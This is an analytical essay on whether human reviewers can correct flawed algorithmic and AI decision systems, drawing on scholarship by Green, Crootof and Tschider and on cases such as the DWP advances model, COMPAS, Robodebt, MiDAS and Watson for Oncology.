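# Can human review remedy a flawed AI system, and how should an organisation decide whether to deploy one?

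## What is human-in-the-loop oversight?

In human-in-the-loop oversight, or human review, a person checks an automated system's output in individual cases and can change it before or as it takes effect. Courts, hospitals, police forces and welfare agencies use it, both with artificial intelligence (AI) and with older software that follows fixed rules. For example, new claimants of Universal Credit, a UK state benefit, can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment arrives. A machine-learning model, a program that derives its scoring rule from past cases, estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent. If the estimate is high, a DWP officer looks at the available information and approves or declines the request.

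DWP expects the officer to stop fraudulent payments before the money leaves and to let honest claimants through when the model has flagged them by mistake. Its fairness assessment for the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), calls this decision the "ultimate safeguard". DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, and estimated fraud and error in them at between £0 and £60 million. According to DWP's transparency record, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the officer sees no risk score and does not learn that a model made the referral. DWP also mixes randomly chosen requests into the officers' work. It compares the officers' decisions on these requests with their decisions on the ones the model flagged, and concludes that the model is about three times as good at finding fraud risk as random selection.

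The assessment also found that the model flagged requests from some age groups more often than requests from claimants aged 35 to 44, yet those flags were correct less often. DWP wrote that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and planned to retrain it, but kept it running in the meantime. One reason it gave was that "a human always reviews the evidence and makes a decision". The department gave the same assurance in November 2026, when it was testing another model that helps pick existing claims for review (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026).

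### The reviewer and the other kinds of oversight

In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define a "human in the loop" as anyone "involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm". This includes the officer who checks a flag, the doctor who chooses whether to consult a diagnostic tool, and the commander who rejects a target that software has recommended. The definition does not require the person to do the job well, so it also includes a clerk who approves everything on the screen.

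Other writers define oversight more strictly. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate activity that aims to reduce risk, and judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection watchdog, reserves the word "meaningful" for involvement that improves the decisions. Those are sensible goals, but the looser definition is better for studying how often reviewers succeed, because it doesn't exclude the reviewers who fail.

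Whether there is a human in the loop also depends on how the system's task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If its task is to travel to a requested floor, no human takes part, since lifts no longer have operators. The passenger does most of the deciding, however, if the task includes choosing the floor. The advances model has the same ambiguity. The officer is in the loop if the task is to make the final decision on a flagged request, but if it is to choose whose requests to flag, no human takes part on most days.

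Gaube and colleagues separate "real-time" oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from "systemic" oversight, where someone watches results across many cases and may have the system retrained or redesigned. That person can spot drift, a change in accuracy over time that no single case would reveal. An audit looks back at decisions after they have taken effect. In institutional oversight, an organisation, regulator or public body decides beforehand whether, and on what terms, anyone may use the system. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, sharply distinguishes institutional oversight from human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk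 score's advice to release a defendant before trial.

The advances model has some oversight of each kind. Officers review requests, DWP tracks the model's performance, and its yearly fairness analysis works as an internal audit. The department exercised institutional oversight when it concluded that it was "reasonable and proportionate" to continue. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, provided external oversight by taking up concerns that the model disadvantaged certain nationalities. The IMA explained in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that, after DWP showed it classified information, it was assured that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that the safeguards are effective. This provides some reassurance, but a model can flag one group more often without using group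 membership as an input. DWP's own analysis had found that non-UK nationals were more likely to be flagged than UK nationals, while officers refused flagged requests from both groups at equivalent rates, a pattern no officer could have seen by deciding one request at a time.

### What people want the reviewer for

The most obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors. If the model flags an honest claimant, for example, an officer can read the file and release the payment. Crootof and colleagues include catching bias in this purpose. An output may fit the training data and still reflect a prejudice that society rejects, and lawmakers may hope that a person will notice.

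A second purpose is to add context, because an output that is right for most people may be wrong for a particular person. Crootof and colleagues describe a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment, assuming that the hospital can give a blood transfusion if the patient needs one. The estimate is no use for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can set it aside. Green explains that this appeals to public agencies in particular because their staff must treat everyone alike and also respond to individual circumstances, and software helps only with the first. But Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that if reviewers tailor every decision to the individual, the agency loses the consistency for which it bought the software.

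People also want a human involved out of respect for the person the decision affects. In the strong form of this argument, a machine's verdict on something important reduces a person to data, and a human's presence is enough to repair this, so almost any human will do. In the weaker form, the human matters because of what he or she does, such as hearing the person's side or weighing unusual facts, so an official who never listens and never changes anything adds nothing.

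Crootof and colleagues think it may be fair to hold reviewers responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to decide, but reviewers often lack these. Crootof and colleagues borrow two terms from the researcher M.C. Elish, who coined the first with Tim Hwang. A "liability sponge" is a person who takes the blame for a decision that he or she could not really affect. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who does so in a way that shields the technology and the people who designed or bought it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

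Their example is the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another ship in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The collision involved a touchscreen navigation and steering system, not an AI model. The system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen pass steering control between stations without realising it. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting its destroyers with a modified version of the system.

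*Humans in the Loop* lists nine roles in all. Lawmakers may want a person to take over when the system fails, give reasons, slow the process down, preserve a job, or connect the system to its users. A person may also be there only to show that someone has acted on the risk. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop serve this last purpose, whatever their official role.

An arrangement can easily serve one of these purposes and fail another. An officer who declined every flagged request would still give the claimant a human decision-maker and an identifiable person behind the refusal, but would catch no errors. Even a good design can help one purpose and hinder another. DWP hides the model's role from its officers, which gives them less reason to defer to it but also leaves them unable to tell a claimant that a model singled out the request, let alone why. So nobody can test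 whether having a "human in the loop" works until the organisation says what the human is there to achieve.

### What policies ask for

Governments have written human review into many rules. Green collected 41 policy documents on public-sector algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about contested risk scores in US criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the principle each one stresses.

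Twenty of the laws restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. The best known is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Twelve of the twenty let people request human review after an automated decision. The wording leaves a gap, because an agency can add even a perfunctory human check at the last step and say that the decision was not solely automated.

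Fourteen documents stress human discretion. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high impact. Similarly, in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a statistical score of the risk that someone will be arrested again, when sentencing defendants. The court acknowledged that the score was imperfect and relied on judges to use their discretion.

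The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement, because their drafters saw that a person can be present and do nothing. A Washington State law lets agencies use facial recognition in certain high-impact decisions only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warns that Article 22 still applies to a decision that a human has merely "rubber-stamped". None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three recurring elements: the reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree, understands how the system works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on the output.

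The counts describe Green's sample, not law worldwide. Ten of the fourteen documents on discretion come from the two contested US fields that he chose to study. Still, the categories are useful for assessing an organisation's assurances. DWP's statement that there is "no automated decision making by the model" addresses the first kind of rule, but does not by itself show that the review is meaningful.

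### Bias, overrides and flaws

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking. Green notes that it can lead to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the person follows bad advice despite evidence against it, like an officer who refuses an advance because of a warning although the papers are in order. In an omission error, the person fails to act because no warning came. Hiding the score guards against commission errors, but it doesn't help with a fraudulent request that the model never flags, because DWP approves requests automatically when none of its fraud controls raises an alarm. An officer will see such a request only if it falls into the random sample. Experiments can measure how strong automation bias is and who is prone to it.

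An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's output. Green argues that people too often override systems in the wrong cases. The advances officer unknowingly overrides a model each time he or she approves a flagged request.

It also matters who employs the reviewer. A provider builds or sells a system, and a deployer uses it in its own work. DWP is both, as no outside firm was involved in the advances model. COMPAS, however, was developed by a company, Northpointe, and is used by courts. In its guidance, Northpointe tells staff to "override the computed risk as appropriate", which leaves the deployer's employees to find the provider's errors.

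A wrong output is a single mistake, such as a flag on one honest claimant, while a flaw is a lasting fault in a system's design, data, target or use that keeps producing mistakes. The flaw may be misapplication, which means using a system for a task, population or setting for which nobody built or tested it. If a model flags certain age groups too readily, an officer who approves an honest claimant's request corrects that output, but the model is just as likely to flag the next honest claimant of the same age.

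DWP also uses the officers' decisions to measure the model's accuracy, counting a flag as correct when the officer refuses payment. The transparency record shows that the model learned from the outcomes of past requests. Not telling officers which requests the model chose makes the comparison with random selection fair. But if officers habitually wrongly refuse payment to some kind of claimant, the statistics will count those refusals as correct flags.

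People disagree about how much an organisation may rely on the reviewer. DWP and the Wisconsin court treat a person's final say as a reason to accept an imperfect system. Green argues that people cannot reliably check these systems, so the promise of review lets agencies justify using ones they should have fixed or rejected. Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight fails easily, but think that organisations can design it to work.

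## Which flaws can a reviewer correct?

Reviewers can correct a wrong output only if they notice that it is wrong, know the right answer or at least a better one, and can act on that knowledge. Noticing the error usually takes information that the system lacked or failed to use. Acting takes time, authority and a control that works.

The legal scholar Charlotte Tschider (2024) gives an example that has them all in *Humans Outside the Loop*. A self-driving truck mistakes a two-way road for one with two lanes in the same direction and heads into oncoming traffic. The person at the wheel sees the traffic, realises that the road runs both ways, and steers back into the correct lane.

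*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a crash in March 2018, when a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian crossing the road. The AI detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its programmers had not provided for people who cross away from a crossing, and it spent the next 4.1 seconds switching between labels such as "bicycle" and "other". It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, about as long as a person takes to react, so nobody relying on the warning could have braked in time. Someone watching the road might have, but the driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone.

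Chiodo and colleagues trace the failures of human review to five sources: the AI, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. A more diligent reviewer addresses only one of these. Similarly, an alert driver does not fix the flaw in Tschider's truck, which will presumably misread the next road of the same kind.

### Six kinds of fault

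Reviewers are best suited to correcting isolated mistakes. If software labels a photograph as showing a person driving, the EDPS notes that an operator needs little time to check the label. The picture contains all the necessary information, and correcting the label is enough because the mistake affects no other picture.

An error that follows a pattern can look just like an isolated one. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court discussed ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS scores for 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation found that Black defendants were far more likely than white ones to receive a wrongly high score, and that white defendants were more likely to receive a wrongly low one. Northpointe, the developer, disputes the analysis. Settling that dispute takes thousands of scores, sorted by race and matched with records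 of who went on to reoffend. A judge could not do this in the courtroom, because the judge sees one defendant and does not yet know whether that person will reoffend.

A system may also predict the wrong thing. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was. Less was spent on Black patients because they had less access to care, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

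Doctors reviewed only some of the algorithm's choices. One of the researchers explains in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias* that the programme enrolled the top few per cent of patients automatically, asked doctors to decide on roughly the next half, and screened out the bottom 50 per cent. A doctor could therefore enrol a sick patient from the middle group, but not one whose low past spending had put them at the bottom. The remedy was to change what the algorithm predicted. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of costs and chronic illness. This version cut the bias by 86 per cent on one measure.

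Misapplication is easier to spot if reviewers know what the provider built the system for. Tschider imagines an organisation that uses AI trained on breast cancer to diagnose prostate cancer. A doctor who knew this could reject the tool without examining any of its diagnoses. But Tschider notes that organisations that license AI may learn little about its limits, because providers guard their trade secrets. In other cases, reviewers misuse the system themselves. The Las Vegas police ran almost half of one year's facial recognition searches on photographs unsuitable for the software, which made false matches much more likely.

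In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use the Las Vegas case to show one of the many ways AI systems fail. They argue that most debate about the ethics of AI assumes that the products do what their makers promise. To test that assumption, they searched a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. They sorted the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures that appear only after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do.

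A reviewer can do least when the system's task is impossible. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would supposedly infer criminality from a person's face. A face contains no such information, so a reviewer would have no right answer to compare with the output. Raji and colleagues think that the task of many predictive policing tools is impossible in practice, because accurate records of when and where crimes happen do not exist. Victims report some crimes more than others, and the police record more crime in the places they patrol. The large improvements in AI since 2022 do not solve this problem, because a better model cannot supply the missing records.

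Other systems make obvious errors. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority continued with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 per cent. Staff checking those results could have rejected every one, but they would have been doing the whole job without help from the software. Review might prevent harm in such a case, but it would not make the system worth deploying.

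A buyer of general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, may not even know whether the system works. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reproduces the taxonomy by Raji and colleagues, says this is partly because it is hard to design representative tests for models with so many uses.

Finally, a system may work as intended and still be wrong to use, because its purpose is unlawful or unjust. Green takes this view of facial recognition in Detroit, where the police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false match. He writes that "no form of human oversight" could make the police's use of it appropriate. He objects partly to its inaccuracy, since the police chief admitted that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time. But he also objects that it violated civil liberties and that the police used it almost exclusively to investigate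 Black suspects. These last two objections could also apply to a more accurate system, and an officer who checks one match at a time does not decide whether or how the police use it.

Reviewers may also share the unjust aim a system serves. The EDPS warns that a reviewer can agree with a system's unfair result, such as loan costs or wages set to the company's advantage.

### Checking a machine that does the job better

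Reviewers can struggle even when a system is sound. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where automatic controllers followed fixed rules. She observed that engineers install a controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job well.

To recognise a fault, the operator has to know how the process ought to behave at each moment, which takes special training or special displays. Even these may not be enough when a computer follows fully specified rules, because it works faster than a person, takes more factors into account and applies more exact criteria. Nobody can check in real time that it is following the rules correctly, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since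 it is unclear whose decision managers should accept in a disagreement if they chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

Operators who only watch also lose the skill they would need to take over, and they would need more skill than usual because something has probably gone wrong by then. Bainbridge adds that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them write a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

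Green applies the argument to algorithms that agencies adopt because they predict more accurately than staff do. He argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

That is true when the reviewer and the system work from the same information, as when a clerk rechecks a score against the form that produced it. It is less true when the reviewer knows something the system doesn't. A physician who knows that a patient refuses blood transfusions can set aside a program's risk estimate, even if the physician is no better than the program at estimating risk. A person who is worse than a system on average can therefore still be right to overrule it in particular cases.

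Much also depends on why the organisation automated the work. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's point to systems that organisations introduce to save money. If a system was chosen only because it was cheaper, its reviewers may well be able to do the job better than it can. But if they check every case properly, the organisation loses much of the saving.

Bainbridge advised making automatic systems easier to check. They "should fail obviously", and if a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should work by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Designers of modern AI often face the same choice and favour performance over ease of checking. Tschider explains that the extra layers of computation in a neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, tend to make it safer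 and more effective but harder for a reviewer to understand.

### When a system needs constant correction

Tschider, the EDPS and Green all think that if a system gives reviewers a lot to correct, that is a reason to fix or abandon it. Reviewers might seem more useful with such a system than with a good one, if a good system's errors are so rare and subtle that they are hard to catch.

Tschider argues that developers make the decisive choices, about the data, the model, the training and the tests, before any reviewer is involved. If they train a system on too few cases, or on cases unlike those it will be used on, they create a risk that no reviewer can overcome. She writes that unsafe AI "can only be saved by better design". She adds that if developers do not know all of a model's risks, it is dangerous to assume that the reviewer will. The promise of a reviewer also lowers expectations,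 since people would probably demand better design if they knew that nobody would step in.

Her claim is narrower than the slogan, because she says in the same sentence that a reviewer cannot "reliably and routinely" save unsafe AI. That allows for cases like the alert truck driver. Better design cannot fix every fault either. It would only make an unjust scheme more efficient, and the remedy for a breast-cancer tool in a prostate clinic is to stop using it there.

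The EDPS's 2025 list of common wrong assumptions includes the belief that human oversight can help address a system's shortcomings. The EDPS wrote that oversight should "complement, not compensate for, systemic weaknesses", because the faults are often subtle and reviewers may lack the time, tools or authority to deal with them. It also warned that organisations that count on reviewers to catch errors may test less thoroughly and put off improvements.

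In May 2026, the EDPS issued its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* to help EU institutions assess themselves. According to the checklist, if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, that is a sign of deficient design, and the institution should not put the system into use until it has properly reduced the risks. The EDPS does not define "frequent", and it describes the checklist as an aid to reflection, not a formal test of compliance.

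Green reaches a similar conclusion about overrides. An agency may want them because it does not trust the algorithm to be accurate and fair, or because the algorithm leaves out something that matters to the decision. Either way, Green says, the agency should improve the algorithm or, if it cannot, stop using it. He doubts that people override in the right cases, and notes that they give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises.

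By contrast, Green notes that the UK Information Commissioner's Office and an EU working party on data protection warn against reviewers who agree with a system too often, since the decisions may then count as solely automated. An agency with few overrides may therefore fail the legal test of human involvement, while the EDPS considers a system with many overrides unfit for use. An agency cannot judge a system or its reviewers by the number of overrides alone, because few overrides may mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers approve everything, and many may mean that the system is poor or that reviewers are changing correct outputs.

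The EDPS's rule also needs to be applied carefully to screening tools. An officer who releases an advance that DWP's model flagged is completing the process as DWP designed it. If officers release flagged advances frequently, many honest claimants are facing the burden of extra checks, but the model may still be useful.

Green's demand that an algorithm take account of every essential consideration is too strict when a consideration rarely arises. Few patients refuse blood transfusions, for example, so a hospital can reasonably leave those cases to its doctors instead of rebuilding or abandoning its software. His argument is much stronger when the algorithm ignores something that matters in most cases.

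### What the Loomis court expected of judges

Green's main legal example is the *Loomis* case. Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales, along with a warning that courts should not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecution asked the judge to consider the scores anyway, and the judge cited them among the reasons for ruling out probation.

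This was arguably a misapplication, even if the scores were accurate. Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff place and manage offenders and plan their treatment. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the developer said he did not design it for sentencing.

Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score whose workings were a trade secret, and that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It let judges consider the score as long as it was not the deciding factor, and it required every sentencing report that contains a score to include written cautions. The cautions state that Northpointe has kept the scoring method secret, that nobody has yet validated the score on Wisconsin's population, that some studies have questioned whether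 it rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that the tool needs constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

Green thinks this leaves judges with contradictory instructions. The court praised risk scores as a source of better information but warned that they may be wrong and biased. It also relied on the sentencing judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Green argues that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to have one if judges may use it only to support what they would have decided anyway. He also doubts that judges can limit a score's influence on them. In experiments with simulated cases, people who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk, often without realising it.

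His dilemma leaves out a middle option, in which a judge treats the score as one consideration among several and lets it tip a close decision. The court listed uses of this kind, such as finding low-risk offenders who could be kept out of prison. But this does not help judges find the wrong scores. Judges learn from the cautions only that some scores are wrong. They have full authority to disregard a score, but they cannot see how the program weighed the defendant's history, and they will not learn for years, if ever, whether its prediction was right.

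A reviewer can sometimes find a clue in the file that a score may be wrong. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even without any violent offences. A judge can notice that mismatch but can't tell from it whether the score is wrong, because such a person may still be more likely than most to become violent.

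The court also had conflicting evidence about the tool's general accuracy. A 2007 study for California's corrections department could not recommend using COMPAS for individuals. A 2010 study for the same department called it reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the conventional standard. An agency can weigh such studies before it adopts a tool and commission another on its own population, but a judge cannot do either in the middle of a sentencing hearing.

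### Harm before the review begins

Some harm happens before a reviewer sees the case. The EDPS gives the example of a system that selects people for arrest and search. Officers may release a suspect after assessing the case, but by then they have already stopped an innocent person. If the system wrongly selects one group more often than others, members of that group will suffer more of these stops even if every later review is perfect.

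A right to request human review after a decision has the same weakness. Green points out that people must seek help after the decision has harmed them, and that many lack the means or knowledge to do so. Those who do ask may wait a long time, and a correction cannot undo the harm they suffer in the meantime. Raji and colleagues describe an automated tenant-screening tool that wrongly gave Davone Jackson an arrest record. The error kept him out of low-income housing, and he lived in a small motel room with his nine-year-old daughter for nearly a year.

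### What reviewers can find by comparing cases

Reviewers can correct isolated mistakes that they can see and have time to fix. In a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), which Green cites, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors of a risk-scoring tool.

Reviewers can also find out more together than alone. In its checklist, the EDPS asks institutions to record and analyse every override and to audit a sample of decisions, for example 10 per cent. It also wants operators to have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a systemic fault. If the combined records show that welfare officers keep releasing flagged payments to claimants of the same age, someone can investigate the pattern.

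A reviewer may notice a flaw in a system's overall results that would not show in any single case. After the BBC exposed cheating in English tests taken by foreign students in the UK, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. Raji and colleagues recount that ETS classed 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 per cent as questionable. An official with one student's file could hardly have checked the voice match, but a method that flagged 97 per cent of tests plainly needed scrutiny. The Home Office lacked the expertise to validate the results, yet it began cancelling visas before getting an expert opinion on the method. Experts for the two sides later gave estimates of the error rate ranging from 1 to 30 per cent.

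Comparing cases also has limits. Reviewers see only the cases that reach them, so the doctors' records would have shown nothing about the patients whom the health algorithm screened out. A log of overrides also won't show an error that reviewers habitually share with the system.

Even those who find a pattern may be unable to do anything about it. Idaho used a formula based on past data to limit the help that people with developmental and intellectual disabilities received from Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Staff who reviewed appeals considered it "beyond my authority and my expertise" to question the results. When people reported sudden, drastic cuts, the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, asked how the state had calculated them and was told that this was a trade secret. A class action lawsuit forced the state to disclose the formula. The state's data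 was so poor that the formula's designers had thrown out two-thirds of the records. An appeal reviewer with more authority could have restored one person's allowance, but only the state could replace the formula.

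## What happened when flawed systems ran with human reviewers?

Idaho's appeal staff could not repair a bad formula. Four better-known systems had different flaws, and the people around them differed in what they could see and do. Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS followed fixed rules, while IBM's Watson for Oncology and Detroit's facial recognition software were AI.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry written by APRA, Australia's banking regulator, the Department of Human Services went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging".

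Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records held only totals for longer periods. The department's software compared those totals with the earnings people had reported. If they differed and the person did not supply better evidence, the software spread the total evenly over the period. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then stops work and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no earnings for those 13 fortnights. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 and to owe money.

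Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the inquiry, explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year. That is unlikely for many people without standard full-time jobs, who often need benefits. It is particularly unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

Averaging was inaccurate, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that, as the department used it, it also did not comply with the legal rules for calculating income. The Law Society Journal recounts that the Department of Social Services warned its sister department in January and February 2015 that the plan might need new legislation. The minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned this. But the proposal that went to cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and the commission found the proposal misleading.

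Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated mismatches and could ask an employer for payslips. Robodebt shifted most of that work to the welfare recipients it flagged, who had to find pay records that were sometimes years old or accept the averaged income figure. In effect, the recipients became the reviewers, but they had no power over the calculation and often didn't know how it worked.

Some staff noticed the problem, including Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who warned the head of the department in 2017 that the process was producing false debts. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals also noticed, and they could cancel debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions that struck down the use of averaging. Each decision helped the person who had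 appealed, but the department kept averaging other people's incomes.

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Its report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The public had criticised the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, but it continued for three more years, until the government conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was unlawful and announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

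A diligent officer could have prevented a false debt by getting the person's payslips. But an officer with the payslips would not have needed the average, so diligent review of every case would have meant abandoning the method. It would also have cost much of the money the government hoped to save.

### MiDAS

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a similar shortcut in MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to detect unemployment benefit fraud. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the software could spread them across the weeks, including weeks when the person had been out of work. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the claimant no longer had reason to open. If no answer came within ten days, the software could issue a finding of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the agency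 could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

This procedure's arithmetic could create a discrepancy where there was none, and its software treated a lack of response as evidence of dishonesty. Even a real discrepancy does not establish fraud, because people also make honest mistakes on forms.

MiDAS made these findings without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015. The agency has acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people in that period, according to Government Technology. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a review the state made public in December 2016 found an error rate of 93 per cent in the computer's determinations.

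MiDAS is especially useful for judging human review because staff took some part in thousands of other fraud findings. While the agency was finishing its check of those cases, Government Technology described their error rate as lower but "still significant". The agency's final figures, from 2017, covered more cases than the December review. In those figures, the error rate was 85 per cent for findings the computer made alone and 44 per cent for those with some human involvement.

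The difference is large, but staff may not have caused all of it. The agency did not randomly assign cases to staff or the computer, so staff may have received easier cases or ones with better evidence. "Some involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a single step in the file.

Even if the staff deserve all the credit for the lower error rate, they had too many false accusations to correct. If 85 of every 100 accusations were false, as in the cases the computer decided alone, staff would have to dismiss about 73 false ones and no true ones to bring the error rate among the rest down to 44 per cent. That would be impressive, but 12 of the 27 people still accused would be innocent. Nobody has published how many accusations Michigan's staff dismissed, so the share of false accusations they actually caught is unknown.

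The evidence reviewers checked would have mattered as much as their effort. A reviewer who rechecked the sums in the file would have found no error, because the software did them correctly. To clear an innocent claimant, a reviewer needed weekly pay records or a conversation with the claimant or employer.

Claimants could also appeal to a judge. State auditors reported in February 2016 that judges had sided with the agency in only 21 per cent of cases that did not involve fraud, according to the local broadcaster FOX 17 (2016). This suggests that the agency also made many errors outside its fraud findings, and that an independent person who heard both sides could find many of the agency's errors, although only for people who appealed.

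The agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. A further audit the next April found that it still needed to explain its accusations better to the people accused (FOX 17 (2016)). In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people whose money it had wrongly taken. The software stayed in use, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that an ageing system and dependence on its vendor made necessary changes difficult.

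### Watson for Oncology

Reviewers had far more power over Watson for Oncology, an AI system that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. A doctor entered the patient's details, and the system listed options with supporting literature. The doctor knew the patient, could read the full record and could choose something else. IBM said it had trained the system on 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals used it, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

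In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal slides that Andrew Norden, a senior IBM Watson Health doctor, had presented a year earlier. The slides contained "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", which IBM's medical specialists and customers had found. The slides attributed these errors to how the system was trained, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. Engineers at IBM and doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it on a few hypothetical patients instead of real ones, and had relied on a few specialists' recommendations instead of treatment guidelines.

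Gizmodo Australia describes one example, a 65-year-old man with lung cancer who also appeared to have severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug that carries a warning about fatal bleeding. A spokesperson for Memorial Sloan Kettering said the case was probably part of a test and not a real patient.

Fortune (2018) reported that no patients were harmed. Healthcare Dive, citing STAT, made the narrower claim that no patients died because of Watson's advice, which leaves room for other harm. Even the broader claim is hard to be sure of, because a patient who gets a second-best treatment may do badly for many reasons, and the doctor may never connect the result with the software. The evidence therefore shows only that nobody has reported a patient harmed by Watson, not that Watson was safe. IBM disputed the allegations, calling them neither accurate nor timely.

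An attentive oncologist would have caught the recommendation for the man with bleeding, since the warning is well known and the bleeding was in his record. A doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida told IBM that the hospital could not use the product for most cases. Human review probably prevented harm here. But a hospital gains little from paying for treatment advice that its doctors ignore, and the doctors spend time reviewing it.

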